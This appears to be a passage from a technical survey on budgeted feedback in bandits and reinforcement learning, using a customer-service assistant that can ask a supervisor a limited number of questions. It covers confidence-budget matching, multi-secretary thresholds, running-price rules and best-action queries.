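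A greedy agent uses each question as soon as it can, so it asks only about refunds. About half the requests are complaints, and the agent never learns which of the two actions is right for them. In at least one version of the problem, it gets at least half of the complaints wrong, so its regret is at least T/4, or 2,500 errors in 10,000 requests, despite asking about 5,000 questions.

This could happen without an adversary if the supervisor were on duty only at times of day when customers ask for refunds. A fixed budget doesn't solve the problem either. If the first 500 requests are all refunds and the rest are complaints, the assistant spends its whole budget on refunds and can expect to mishandle about half of the 9,500 complaints. In both cases, the assistant should have saved some questions for later.

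### Confidence-budget matching

Efroni and colleagues propose a rule called confidence-budget matching, which makes the agent save questions by refusing to ask about actions it already knows well. The agent keeps a confidence interval for the reward of each action and takes the action whose interval reaches highest. An interval can reach high because the action is good or because the agent has rarely tested it, so this choice also leads the agent to test neglected actions. The agent then asks if

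width of the chosen action's interval ≥ α / √B(t)

Here B(t) is the total number of questions granted up to round t, including those already used, and α depends on the type of problem. With A actions, α is proportional to √A, apart from a logarithmic factor. The width of an interval based on n answers is proportional to 1/√n, so under this rule the agent asks about an action only if it has had fewer than about B(t)/A answers about that action.

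With 10 policies and 500 questions, each policy can get about 50 answers. If the assistant follows a policy that has already had 50, it doesn't ask, and the questions set aside for the other policies stay available.

The threshold depends on the number of questions granted so far, not on the number left. If all 500 are available at the start, the threshold is the same whether the assistant has used 10 or 490. The logarithmic factor raises the threshold by about 12% between requests 1,000 and 10,000, but it widens the intervals equally, so the limit of 50 answers per policy doesn't change. The assistant stops asking because it has become more certain, not because the threshold has risen. If questions are granted over time, B(t) grows and the threshold falls. With 5 new questions per 100 requests, each policy can receive up to 5 answers by request 1,000 and 50 by the end.

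The example with refunds and complaints has four combinations of request and action. By request 1,000, the agent has been granted about 500 questions, or about 125 per combination, ignoring logarithmic factors. Once it has used 250 on refunds, it stops asking about them, even when a refund request adds a question to its budget, so the other 250 remain available for complaints. Regret then grows in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors, instead of T.

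### Why the agent never exceeds its budget

The agent doesn't need a separate counter to enforce a hard cap. Suppose it has asked n questions out of a budget of B. Each time it asked, the interval was at least α/√B wide, so the n widths add up to at least nα/√B. But each answer narrows an interval, and with a suitable α the n widths can't add up to more than α√n. Together, these give:

nα/√B ≤ α√n, so n ≤ B

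The argument also holds for a growing budget, because the threshold was higher when the budget was smaller. More generally, if an algorithm's regret grows as αT^β, Efroni and colleagues recommend a threshold of about αB(t)^(β−1), or α/√B(t) when β is 1/2.

The version they analyze for ordinary bandits stops asking about an action after about B/(4A) answers, so the assistant would use at most 130 of its 500 questions. They acknowledge that this is wasteful and say a limit near B/A would improve the constants, but they kept the general form because it carries over to problems where the agent can't simply count answers per action.

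### What the agent loses

The regret bound has two parts. In rounds where the agent asks, it loses no more than an ordinary bandit algorithm that sees every reward, which is of order √(AT). In rounds where it doesn't ask, the interval is narrower than the threshold. The best action's reward is almost certainly no higher than the top of the chosen interval, and the chosen action's reward is no lower than the bottom, so the loss is at most the width. Up to logarithmic factors, the total is therefore:

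Regret ≤ √(AT) + the sum of √(A/B(t)) over all rounds

When all B questions are available at the start, the main term is T√(A/B), or about 1,410 errors for the assistant. A replaces the ln N in the bound for asking at random moments, because each answer now scores only one action. The difference is small for 10 policies. With 100,000 policies, 500 questions would be too few to test even 1% of them.

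With all its constants included, the bound on the assistant's errors is above 50,000, so it is useless for a run of 10,000 requests. The intervals in the proof are wide because they have to hold for every action and round at once. For a policy with 50 answers and a success rate of 80%, they are about five times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval. If the assistant can query the human on 5% of requests, the bound only becomes useful in runs of several hundred thousand requests.

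Efroni and colleagues also prove that no strategy can guarantee regret below T√(A/B)/140 when B is larger than A. For the assistant, this lower bound is about 10 errors, so the theory establishes how regret grows but only places its actual size within a very wide range.

When there are too many actions to test separately, the agent can describe each one by d numerical features and assume that the action's expected reward is a weighted sum of those features. An answer about one action then helps the agent estimate the rewards of the others. In these linear bandits, confidence-budget matching has regret of order dT/√B, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for any number of actions, even if an adversary chooses which ones are available in each round. The lower bound on regret is dT/(80√B).

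### Budgets released over time

The sum of √(A/B(t)) shows how much it matters when questions become available. The table compares five ways of giving the assistant 500 questions over 10,000 requests. The last column is this sum, with each request contributing at most 1 and constants and logarithms left out.

| Release | Growth of regret | Sum for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| All B at the start | T√(A/B) | 1,410 |
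| t^c questions by round t, with c = 0.675 | √A × T^(1 − c/2) | 2,120 |
| b = 25 questions every k = 500 requests | √(ATk/b) | 2,400 |
| εt questions by round t, with ε = 0.05 | √(AT/ε) | 2,630 |
| All B for the last 500 requests | T | 9,570 |

Compared with having everything at the start, steady release makes the sum less than twice as large, and holding everything back until the end makes it almost seven times as large.

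The upper and lower bounds imply that, in the worst case, an agent that knows the release schedule in advance can do at most logarithmically better than one that sees only the questions granted so far. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether advance knowledge helps in other cases.

They also assume that unused questions never expire. But if a supervisor can answer 20 questions a day, a question not asked on Monday can't be added to Tuesday's. The agent then can't save questions for complaints past the end of the day, and the rule may hold back questions that will be lost anyway. Efroni and colleagues mention expiry dates, limits on how many unused questions an agent can store, and budgets that fluctuate at random as open problems. *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (2026) analyzes a related problem in which an agent allocates resources that are replenished, and gives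 bounds for known and unknown replenishment rates.

### One question per episode

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a series of steps, and each action can change the situations that follow. Suppose each customer request becomes a conversation, or episode, of 20 steps. Standard methods use the reward of every step, so 10,000 conversations require 200,000 ratings. Efroni and colleagues let the agent see how each conversation unfolds but limit how many steps it can ask the supervisor to rate.

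An agent that sees every reward can expect regret of order √(SAH³T) over T episodes, where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. Limiting the agent to one question per episode adds a term of the same order, so one rating per conversation keeps the worst-case order of regret and reduces the number of ratings from 200,000 to 10,000. The agent still has to learn how its actions affect later steps, which is hard enough that having fewer ratings doesn't change the order. After seeing each conversation, it uses the widths of its confidence intervals to choose which step to ask about.

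The agent needs even fewer questions if most steps carry no reward. If only a tenth of the combinations of situation, action and step carry a reward, one question every 10 conversations is enough. But the agent must know in advance an upper limit on how many combinations carry a reward.

More detailed ratings don't always help. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies agents that receive one rating for each segment of an episode. Dividing the episode into more segments helps if each rating is only a yes or no, but doesn't reduce regret substantially if each rating is the sum of the rewards in the segment.

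An agent that doesn't have to perform well while it learns can leave its questions until later. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023), the agent first explores without rewards. It then picks the steps whose ratings would be most informative, asks a human whether each action was good or bad, and works out a strategy from the answers. The number of questions depends on the length of an episode and the complexity of the human's judgements, but not on the complexity of the environment or how close to optimal the strategy has to be. This result requires the human to be more likely than chance to answer correctly, by a fixed margin, on every question.

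Asking late works here because mistakes during exploration don't count, as they would if the agent were judged on regret. Exploring first also gives the agent a large set of steps to choose its questions from. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) also selects questions from a set of recorded steps, and proves that the part of the error due to missing labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√B.

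### Stopping before the budget runs out

Confidence-budget matching can continue asking after the best action is clear. If the budget grows faster than the number of rounds, the agent asks in every round. Merlis, Efroni and Mannor (2021), in *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits*, criticize this as wasteful and propose a rule called BuFALU, which works as follows:

1. Find the leader, the action whose interval has the highest lower end, and the challenger, the other action whose interval reaches highest.
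2. If the leader's whole interval lies above the challenger's, follow the leader without asking.
3. Otherwise, take whichever of the two has the wider interval. If the top of that interval is more than ε above the bottom of the leader's, try that action and ask.
4. If not, follow the leader without asking.

If ε is proportional to √(A/B(t)), up to a logarithmic factor, the worst-case regret is of the same order as for confidence-budget matching. The agent then exceeds its budget by at most one question per action. If a single action is best, the number of questions grows only logarithmically with T.

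In a simulation with 100,000 rounds, one action always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. BuFALU asked about 1/150 as many questions as the alternatives, including confidence-budget matching, but had four times their regret. Merlis and colleagues calculate that BuFALU does better overall if each question subtracts more than 0.0025 from the reward, or 0.25% of the reward from the best action.

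With a second action that always gave 1, BuFALU used all the questions it was allowed. An agent can't distinguish an exact tie from a very small difference, however many answers it gets. Merlis and colleagues prove that when several actions are equally good, on the order of log T questions are generally no longer enough for consistently low regret. If the assistant has two equally good refund policies, it may therefore waste most of its questions comparing them. A designer who knows the smallest difference worth detecting can avoid this by keeping ε just below it.

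### When rewards change over time

Spending the budget early is risky if the best action can change, because the agent then has no questions left to find out. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, study this problem and compare the agent with the best action in each round, not the best single action overall. They measure change by V, which adds up the largest change in any action's expected reward from each round to the next. The best achievable regret, up to logarithmic factors, is of order:

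(AV)^(1/3) × T / B^(1/3)

If one policy's success rate falls by 50 percentage points at one moment and another's rises by 50 points at a different moment, V is 1. The formula then gives about 2,710 errors for the assistant, compared with 1,410 when nothing changes. Halving the regret also takes eight times as many questions, instead of four times as many.

Their algorithm spreads its questions almost evenly over the run. It starts tests at several time scales, so that short tests can catch sudden changes and long ones gradual changes. In each test, the agent first asks a batch of questions, then repeats its actions in the same proportions without asking. If it tried a policy in 20 of the 50 rounds with questions, it uses that policy 40% of the time for the rest of the test. These batches use only part of the budget, so the agent asks more questions when its total falls too far below an even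 pace, which for the assistant would be 250 questions by request 5,000. The agent doesn't need to know V in advance.

### Choosing a more informative case

Even when rewards don't change, an agent can do better than asking about whatever arrives first. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that sends each prompt to one of several language models. The agent asks at regular intervals, which for the assistant would be every 20 requests. It can ask about any earlier prompt, and it picks the one whose features the previous answers cover least.

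This also solves the problem with refunds and complaints. If a question becomes available when a refund request arrives, the agent can use it on an earlier complaint. Wei and colleagues point out that an agent that can ask only about the current prompt could have regret proportional to T, because its schedule is predictable. Looking back reduces the regret to order dT/√B, up to logarithmic factors, if the human scores all K models in each answer. The regret is √K times higher if the human scores only the model that responded. This works only if the human can still judge an old case.

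Sometimes the agent sees a hint of how its action turned out before it decides whether to ask. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) uses such hints to decide which outcomes to measure. Its agent is more likely to ask when its plausible policies would have chosen different actions and when the outcome is still uncertain after the hint. The agent bases its overall rate of asking on the number of questions left, and it asks exactly B questions.

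In one example, the hint reveals only whether an answer would be informative, not which action is better. An agent that waits for an informative round to ask has regret of at most 1/2, however long the run, while one that must decide whether to ask before seeing the hint has worst-case regret of at least T/(8B) for T rounds and B questions. With a million rounds and 500 questions, that lower bound is 250.

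In simulations with 100,000 rounds and 3,000 questions, their method had substantially lower regret than an agent that asked in the first 3,000 rounds. This is consistent with the proof that questions can move to the front without loss, because that proof assumes that every round presents the same situation, while in these simulations an answer could be worth much more in one round than in another.

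Lee and Kosorok also tested the method on video recommendations, where the hint was whether a viewer watched for more than seven seconds and the answer was how much of the video they watched. Using the hint helped most when the agent could ask in 4% to 8% of rounds. With smaller budgets, the agent used most of its questions in an initial phase of asking every round and had few left to ask selectively.

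## Saving questions for the decisions that matter most

When an agent has nothing left to learn, an answer helps only with the decision at hand, so the agent should save its questions for the decisions where an answer prevents the most harm. Suppose a supervisor correctly settles every refund request that an assistant asks about. If the assistant has a 30% chance of mishandling a $200 refund, asking saves $60 on average. If it has a 50% chance of mishandling a $10 refund, asking saves only $5 on average. The assistant should therefore ask about the $200 refund, although a rule based on uncertainty alone would choose the $10 one.

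Saving questions is difficult because the assistant has to decide whether to ask about each request before it sees the next one. A question that would bring a benefit of $60 now might bring $90 if saved for tomorrow, or there might be no better use for it in the rest of the run. We assume for now that the assistant can estimate the benefit of asking about the current request and knows how often benefits of each size occur.

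### The opportunity cost of a question

Let V(t, b) be the highest total benefit the agent can expect with t rounds and b questions left, before it sees the next request. When a request with benefit x arrives, the agent has two options:

- If it asks, it can expect x + V(t − 1, b − 1).
- If it doesn't ask, it can expect V(t − 1, b).

It should therefore ask when

x ≥ V(t − 1, b) − V(t − 1, b − 1)

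The right-hand side is the expected future benefit lost by having one question fewer. *Tight Lower Bounds for the Multi-Secretary Problem via Bellman Certificates* (Zhang, 2026) gives a short proof that this rule is optimal when benefits are drawn independently from a known distribution. V(t, b) is the value of the better of the two options, averaged over all possible values of x, so the agent can calculate the whole table backwards from the last round.

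Take benefits spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one request and one question left, the agent always asks and gains 0.5 on average. With two requests and one question left, it asks about the first if the benefit is at least 0.5. Half the time it does, for an average gain of 0.75, and otherwise it waits and gains 0.5, so V(2, 1) = 0.625. That is the threshold for a single question with three requests left. In general, if c is the opportunity cost, then V(t, b) = V(t − 1, b) + (1 − c)²/2, which gives these thresholds:

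| Requests left, counting the present one | 1 question | 2 questions | 3 questions | 4 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.742 | 0.579 | 0.421 | 0.258 |
| 4 | 0.695 | 0.5 | 0.305 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With four requests and two questions left, the threshold for asking is 0.5. It rises to 0.625 if the agent asks, because one question is left for the next three requests, and falls to 0.375 if the agent doesn't, because two are left. In Helmbold and Panizza's game with a perfect expert, the chance of asking likewise fell after the agent asked and rose after it didn't, although there the agent was guarding against an adversary.

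An agent that follows the table earns 1.32 on average from four requests and two questions. It would earn 1.0 by asking about the first two requests, and 1.4 if it could see all four benefits in advance.

### Following the ratio of questions to requests

The assistant's full table has about five million entries, which a computer can fill in quickly, but a simple formula does almost as well. Bray (2019), in *The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations*, analyzes the threshold 1 − b/t for benefits spread evenly between 0 and 1. With this threshold, the share of requests that qualify equals b/t, the ratio of questions left to requests left. In the multisecretary problem, an employer interviews applicants one at a time and must hire or reject each on the spot. Hiring an applicant corresponds to asking a question.

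The assistant starts with 500 questions for 10,000 requests and a threshold of 0.95. If it has used 400 questions by request 5,000, it has 100 left for the other 5,000 requests, so the threshold rises to 0.98. If it has used only 100, the threshold falls to 0.92.

This threshold stays the same on average. The assistant asks with probability b/t, so the expected ratio after the next request is (b − b/t)/(t − 1), which is again b/t. At the start, each question raises the threshold 19 times as much as a request without a question lowers it, but requests without a question are 19 times as common. The changes get larger towards the end of the run. A question raises the threshold by about 0.0001 at the start, and by about 0.01 when 100 requests and 5 questions are left.

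Regret here is how much less total benefit the agent gets than someone who sees all T benefits in advance and picks the B highest. For the assistant, the 500 highest benefits add up to about 487.5. Bray proves that the simple formula has regret of at most ln(T + 1)/8, or about 1.15. For a budget of 5%, the same calculation lowers this bound to about 0.2.

Regret grows this slowly because most mistakes lose very little. With t requests left, the agent can predict the lowest benefit worth a question to within about 1/√t. It can make a mistake only if the current benefit falls in that range, which has a probability of about 1/√t, and the mistake then loses about 1/√t. The expected loss per request is therefore about 1/t, and these losses add up to about ln T. No rule can do much better. Bray shows that when the budget covers half the requests, every rule has regret of at least ln(T)/16 − 1/4.

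### Why a fixed threshold loses more

An assistant could instead keep the threshold at 0.95 for the whole run. About 500 requests would then qualify, with a standard deviation of about 22 between runs. If too many qualify, the assistant runs out of questions early and misses valuable requests at the end, and if too few do, it has questions left over. Lowering the threshold to about 0.946 reduces its regret from about 8.5 to about 1.3, because the extra requests that then qualify are worth almost as much as the others.

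A fixed rule loses more when stakes come in distinct levels. Suppose asking saves $100 on 4% of requests, $40 on 2% and $1 on the rest. The assistant can expect 400 high-stakes and 200 medium-stakes requests, so its 500 questions would cover all the high-stakes requests and half the medium-stakes ones, saving about $44,000. If it asks about every high-stakes request and flips a coin for each medium-stakes one, it loses about $765 of these savings on average. In a run 100 times as long, with 100 times as many questions, it would lose about 10 times as much.

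Arlotto and Gurvich (2017), in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, prove that any rule that fixes its probabilities of asking in advance generally incurs regret of order √T. This includes thresholds that rise or fall on a schedule, which can't respond to the number of questions the agent has used.

The paper's own policy, which it calls Budget-Ratio, recomputes the ratio b/t before every decision and compares it with a few fixed levels. In the example, it works as follows:

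- Below 5%, ask only about high-stakes requests.
- From 5% to 53%, ask about medium-stakes requests too.
- At 53% or above, ask about everything.

The 5% level is halfway between 4%, the share of high-stakes requests, and 6%, the combined share of high- and medium-stakes requests. When the ratio is below 5%, the assistant asks only about high-stakes requests, so the ratio tends to rise. When the ratio is just above 5%, the assistant also asks about medium-stakes requests, so the ratio tends to fall. The ratio therefore stays close to 5% until shortly before the end.

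Arlotto and Gurvich prove that the regret of this policy never exceeds a constant, however long the run. Over the last r requests, the policy can correct the number of questions by about 1% of r, while chance changes it by about √(0.05r). The correction is larger when r is above about 500, so the policy can make up for bad luck until the last few hundred requests, which are no harder in a longer run. When benefits come in fixed levels, an early mistake is also easy to undo, because a $40 request that the assistant passes over will be followed by others worth exactly as much.

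The constant depends on how common the rarest level is. If medium-stakes requests made up 0.2% of the total instead of 2%, and the budget fell in the middle of that narrow band, the correction would be only 0.1% of r. It would outweigh chance only when r was above about 50,000, more than the assistant's whole run. Arlotto and Gurvich credit Robert Kleinberg with an example of this kind and show that even the best possible rule has high regret in it.

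A fixed rule is sometimes good enough. If the assistant had only 250 questions and expected 400 high-stakes requests, it could ask about each one until its questions ran out. The requests it missed would be worth no more than those it had asked about. Arlotto and Gurvich prove that regret is bounded in this case too.

### Keeping pace isn't enough

An agent can ask questions at the right rate and still ask about the wrong requests. Arlotto and Gurvich discuss an earlier policy that recomputes b/t and asks with that probability, giving priority to the highest stakes. Suppose the assistant has 400 questions and expects 400 high-stakes requests. When b/t drifts above 4%, the policy asks about a few medium-stakes requests, and when b/t drifts below 4%, it skips a few high-stakes ones to save questions. It does both about equally often, so throughout the run it uses questions on $40 requests that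 it could have used on $100 ones, and its regret keeps growing with the length of the run.

Budget-Ratio avoids this at 4% because it asks only about high-stakes requests until the ratio reaches 5%, when it starts asking about medium-stakes requests too.

How fast regret has to grow depends on how the benefits are distributed. Zhang summarizes the known rates for the best possible rule:

| Benefits | Growth of regret |
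|---|---|
| A fixed set of levels | Bounded |
| A continuous range, such as 0 to 1 | log T |
| Two continuous ranges with a gap between them | (log T)² |
| A continuous range with few requests near the threshold | T^(β/(2(β + 1))) |

In the last row, the chance that a benefit lies within ε of the threshold is proportional to ε^(β + 1). Regret grows as T^(1/4) when β = 1, and the rate approaches √T as β increases.

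The third row is Zhang's contribution. Suppose benefits lie either between $0 and $10 or between $90 and $100, and the budget equals the expected number of requests in the upper range. The last question is then worth over $90 if slightly more of these requests arrive than expected, and under $10 if slightly fewer do. Earlier work achieved regret of order (log T)², and Zhang proves that no rule can improve on that order. Zhang gives √T as the usual rate for fixed thresholds.

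### Learning the distribution from earlier requests

The rules so far need to know the distribution of benefits. An agent without this knowledge can estimate it from earlier requests, whether or not it asked about them, as long as it can judge the benefit of each. Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues (2008), in *Online Auctions and Generalized Secretary Problems*, describe an algorithm that Kleinberg published in 2005. It assumes only that the requests arrive in random order. For the assistant, it works like this:

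1. Use at most 250 questions on the first 5,000 requests, choosing them by this same method on a smaller scale.
2. Find the 250th highest benefit among those 5,000 requests.
3. In the second half, ask about every request with at least that benefit until the questions run out.

The assistant divides the first half in the same way, using at most 125 questions on the first 2,500 requests, and keeps halving both numbers until it reaches a single question for the first few requests. Each time the number of requests doubles, it therefore resets its threshold to a level that 5% of the earlier requests reached.

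*New Results for the k-Secretary Problem* guarantees a fraction 1 − 5/√B of the best possible total, which is about 78% with 500 questions and nothing with 25 or fewer. *Additively Competitive Secretaries* (2026) explains that the algorithm's regret is of order √B and that no algorithm can do better for every set of values. The extra regret arises because the agent doesn't know the values in advance, so it can't tell from a limited sample whether a moderate benefit is worth taking or whether enough better ones are still to come.

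### A threshold for an unknown future

If an adversary chooses both the benefits and their order, an agent can't use earlier requests to predict later ones. Suppose each request matters 10 times as much as the one before, up to some unknown point, after which all the rest are trivial. An agent with one question has to guess where the increase will stop. Babaioff and colleagues point out that no algorithm can guarantee more than about 1/T of the best possible benefit on such sequences, where T is the number of requests.

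The agent can do better if it knows that every benefit lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Chakrabarty, Zhou and Lukose, in *Budget Constrained Bidding in Keyword Auctions and Online Knapsack Problems*, give a rule for advertisers who buy clicks with a fixed budget. Applied to questions, it says to ask if the benefit is at least

(Ue/L)^z × L/e

where z is the share of the budget already used and e is about 2.718. If benefits range from $1 to $100, the assistant's thresholds are:

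| Questions used | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.37 |
| 89 | $1 |
| 125 | $1.49 |
| 250 | $6.07 |
| 375 | $24.63 |
| 450 | $57.09 |
| 500 | $100 |

The assistant asks about each of the first 89 requests, whatever they are worth. After that, the threshold doubles with about every 62 questions.

The total benefit is at least 1/(ln(U/L) + 1) of the best possible total, or about 18% for this range. This is because the assistant passed up only requests worth less than the final threshold, so swapping in requests it missed can't raise the total much above 500 times that threshold. Each question it asked was worth at least the threshold at the time, and those thresholds add up to 500 times the final threshold, divided by ln(U/L) + 1.

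To see why the rule spreads its questions this way, suppose 500 requests worth $1 arrive first, followed by 500 worth slightly more, and so on, and the sequence can stop at any time. If it stops after the first 500, the assistant earns $89 of a possible $500. If it stops once benefits reach $2, the assistant earns about $178 of a possible $1,000, the same share. Using more questions on the $1 requests would leave too few for the later ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve a ratio better than ln(U/L). According to *Threshold Policies with Tight Guarantees for Online Selection with Convex Costs* (2023), a later proof raised this limit to ln(U/L) + 1, which the rule achieves.

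This threshold depends only on the number of questions used, so it can only rise. If requests were random, it should fall during a long wait for a good one, because fewer chances would remain to use the leftover questions. But an adversary may save the best requests for the end, so a long wait is no reason to lower it. The rule can be applied without knowing how many rounds there will be.

The same caution leaves many questions unused in ordinary conditions. In a simulation by Chakrabarty and colleagues, an advertiser following the rule had $1,000 to spend against random competing bids. It stopped winning auctions about a fifth of the way through and left $425 unspent. It earned about 40% of what it could have earned knowing all the other bids, well above the guaranteed 13%.

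They then added a "sniping" rule that takes the remaining time into account. The advertiser bids the higher of its usual amount and the amount that would spread the remaining budget over all the remaining clicks. In the simulation, this raised the share to more than 70% and left only about $50 unspent. On prices collected for the keyword "auto insurance", it raised the share from about 50% to about 67%. They chose the lower limit L separately for each test of the original rule on these prices, so a deployed system might do worse.

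When ads are bought one at a time, sniping provably never lowers the profit. The assistant can safely do something similar by asking about every remaining request once it has as many questions left as requests. This helps only at the very end, because each question uses one unit of the budget, however little it is worth. To lower the threshold earlier, the assistant has to assume something about the requests still to come.

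### A running price for each question

Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, analyze a rule that adapts to the requests without estimating their distribution. The agent keeps an internal price, μ, as a stand-in for the opportunity cost of a question. For the assistant, the rule is:

1. Ask if the benefit is above μ and a question is left.
2. After a question, raise μ by η(1 − B/T), where η is a small step size.
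3. After a request without a question, lower μ by η × B/T, but not below zero.

With η at 0.01, the threshold for asking rises by 0.0095 after a question and falls by 0.0005 after a request without one, so it stays level when the assistant asks about one request in 20. Zliobaite and colleagues' method used equal steps and needed a separate check to keep to a 5% budget. Here the unequal steps mostly keep the assistant within that budget.

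*Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023) expresses the same price as η times the number of questions used beyond the per-round allowance since the price was last zero. If η is 0.01, an agent that has gone 50 questions over the allowance since then has a price of 0.5.

This also limits how early the budget can run out. Suppose benefits lie between 0 and 1 and the price starts at 0.95. The assistant never asks when the price is above 1, so the price can't exceed 1.0095, and the assistant can't get more than six questions ahead of an even pace. The budget therefore can't run out more than about 120 requests before the end, whatever sequence of requests arrives.

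If benefits suddenly halve, the threshold for asking a question takes about 900 requests to fall from 0.95 to 0.5, and the assistant might not ask anything in the meantime. A larger step size would shorten this delay but make the threshold fluctuate more when nothing has changed. Balseiro and colleagues prove that a step size proportional to 1/√T gives regret of order √T when requests come from one unknown distribution. The order is the same when the distribution follows a repeating pattern, such as weekdays and weekends.

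The constants make this guarantee useless for the assistant. If each question's benefit is between 0 and 1, the bound is about 2,120, but 500 questions can't have a total benefit above 500. With a 5% budget, the bound is informative only for runs of more than about 190,000 requests.

If an adversary chooses the requests, the rule guarantees a fixed share of the best possible total, and the share is smaller when questions are scarcer. For the assistant, that share is one twentieth in the long run. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) credits Balseiro and colleagues with the first guarantees for both random and adversarial requests. The agent runs the same algorithm in both cases, so it doesn't need to know which one it faces.

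Other price rules do better when requests are random. *A First-Order Learning Algorithm for Online Resource Allocation with Constant Regret* (2026) reviews methods that update a price after each request and have regret of order (log T)² or, under further conditions, log T. Its goal is regret that does not grow with T, without repeatedly solving a large optimization problem. A designer can also replace the fixed target B/T with the current ratio b/t, so an agent that has asked fewer questions than planned will ask more often later.

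### When the benefit is unknown in advance

To use the running price, the agent still has to know what a question is worth before asking it. In bandits with knapsacks, the agent learns an action's reward and how much of the budget it uses only after taking it, so it has to spend part of the budget learning which actions are worth the budget they use. Balseiro and colleagues note that regret then depends on the number of possible actions, because the agent has to try them, while their own regret bound doesn't depend on that number.

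An agent can combine estimates of the benefit with a running price. *AFA-BANDIT* (2026) does this for a classifier that can buy several pieces of information about each case under a total budget. The classifier chooses the set with the highest estimated value minus the price times the set's cost. It then adjusts the price by the gap between what it spent and the average budget per case, B/T. The step size shrinks over time, so the price reacts strongly at first and less later.

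The same approach extends to budgets that refill, as when a supervisor has time for new questions each day. In the algorithm of *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets*, the agent leaves the price unchanged during rounds when a shortage forces it to do nothing. If the price fell during those rounds, the agent would ask questions more freely right after a shortage.

### What the rules don't count

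The main objection to all these rules is that they leave out what the assistant learns from an answer. In the example with three levels, asking about a low-stakes request saves $1, so the assistant almost never asks. But suppose it has misunderstood a return deadline, and the mistake will cost $1 on each of 3,000 later requests. One answer correcting it would save about $3,000, or 30 times as much as asking about a high-stakes request.

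Learning can also make saved questions worth less than V(t, b) implies, because V assumes that benefits keep the same distribution throughout the run. If answers make the assistant more accurate, later questions have fewer errors to prevent. Both effects are reasons to set a lower threshold early in the run.

An agent could add the expected value of future improvements to x, but the best decision would then depend on t, b, and everything the agent has learned so far. As in the problem Krueger and colleagues studied, the exact calculation would be too large, so the agent would need a rule of thumb.

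## Getting the answer before acting

An agent can save its questions for its worst errors only if it can predict where they are likely. Russo and colleagues show that questions can greatly reduce regret even when the agent can't predict this, as long as it gets each answer before acting. They study best-action queries, in which the agent asks which action is best in the current round and then takes it. It can do this at most B times in T rounds.

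In Russo and colleagues' content-moderation example, a query sends a post to a human reviewer, who decides whether the platform flags it. Meta prioritizes posts for review by how harmful they could be, how quickly they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. Russo and colleagues' method picks posts at random, without considering any of these factors.

### How a question can lower regret below zero

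Regret is measured against the best single policy, which itself makes errors. An agent that asks before acting takes the best action for that request, so its regret for that round is zero, or negative if the best single policy would have erred. Negative regret offsets regret from other rounds.

Suppose the assistant has two policies, and each has an independent 50% chance of being right on each of 10,000 requests. Without asking questions, the assistant can expect 5,000 errors whatever it does. The better of the two policies will, by luck, make only about 4,972 errors on average, so the expected regret is about 28. If the assistant asks, it errs only when both policies are wrong. Each question therefore lowers the chance of an error from 50% to 25%, and about 113 questions bring the expected regret to zero.

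An adversary can make questions less valuable by having the policies agree more often. If the policies disagree on a fraction d of the T rounds, their error counts differ by about √(dT) through luck, while B questions save about Bd/2 errors. The luck term exceeds the savings by the most when d is T/B², and the excess is then of order T/B. With a million rounds and 10,000 questions, the worst case for the agent is when the policies disagree on about 1% of rounds.

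### Hedge with random questions

Russo and colleagues first assume that the agent sees the losses of all N policies after every round, whether or not it asked. Their algorithm adds random questions to Hedge:

1. Before the run, choose B of the T rounds at random.
2. In those rounds, ask for the best action and take it.
3. In all other rounds, follow the policy that Hedge picks.
4. After every round, update the weights as usual.

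The proof compares everything with an ideal agent that takes the best action in every round. Let D be the number of extra errors that the best single policy makes compared with this ideal. Without questions, Hedge with learning rate η makes at most this many extra errors:

(D + ln N/η) / (1 − η)

The agent makes no extra errors in rounds where it asks. Because it chooses those rounds at random, the questions remove a share B/T of the extra errors on average, which leaves:

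(1 − B/T) × (D + ln N/η) / (1 − η)

If η equals B/T, the two factors cancel and at most D + T ln N/B extra errors remain. The best policy makes D of them itself, so:

Expected regret ≤ T ln N / B

A high learning rate η normally makes Hedge adjust too strongly to chance differences between policies, which adds roughly ηD errors. Asking questions prevents about as many errors, so the agent can learn faster without losing accuracy. When B/T is below Hedge's usual learning rate, the agent keeps the usual rate and its regret stays on the order of √T.

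Regret is therefore of order min(√T, T/B), ignoring constants and the factor for N. Russo and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order. Their proof uses sequences of independent draws from one distribution, so the limit applies even without an adversary.

With a million rounds, the rate is 1,000 without questions. The first 1,000 questions don't improve it, but 10,000 questions, covering 1% of the rounds, cut it to 100. For the assistant with 10 policies and 10,000 requests, 500 questions lower the bound from 107 errors to 46. With fewer than about 215 questions, Hedge's ordinary bound is lower.

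### When feedback comes only from questions

A platform that leaves a post up may never find out whether the post was harmful. Russo and colleagues therefore also study an agent that sees losses only in the rounds where it asks. In those rounds, it still learns the best action before acting, and afterwards it sees how every policy would have done.

The agent now uses the label-efficient version of Hedge and asks with probability about B/T. An estimated loss can be as large as T/B, so the factor 1 − η in the proof becomes 1 − ηT/B. The factors cancel when η is (B/T)², which gives a bound of T² ln N/B².

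The best achievable rate is min(T/√B, T²/B²), again up to the factor for N. The first term is the standard rate for label-efficient prediction, and the second is lower once B exceeds T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the rates are:

| Questions | All losses seen | Feedback only from questions | Same feedback, but answers come after acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
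| 31,600 | 32 | 1,000 | 5,620 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 3,160 |

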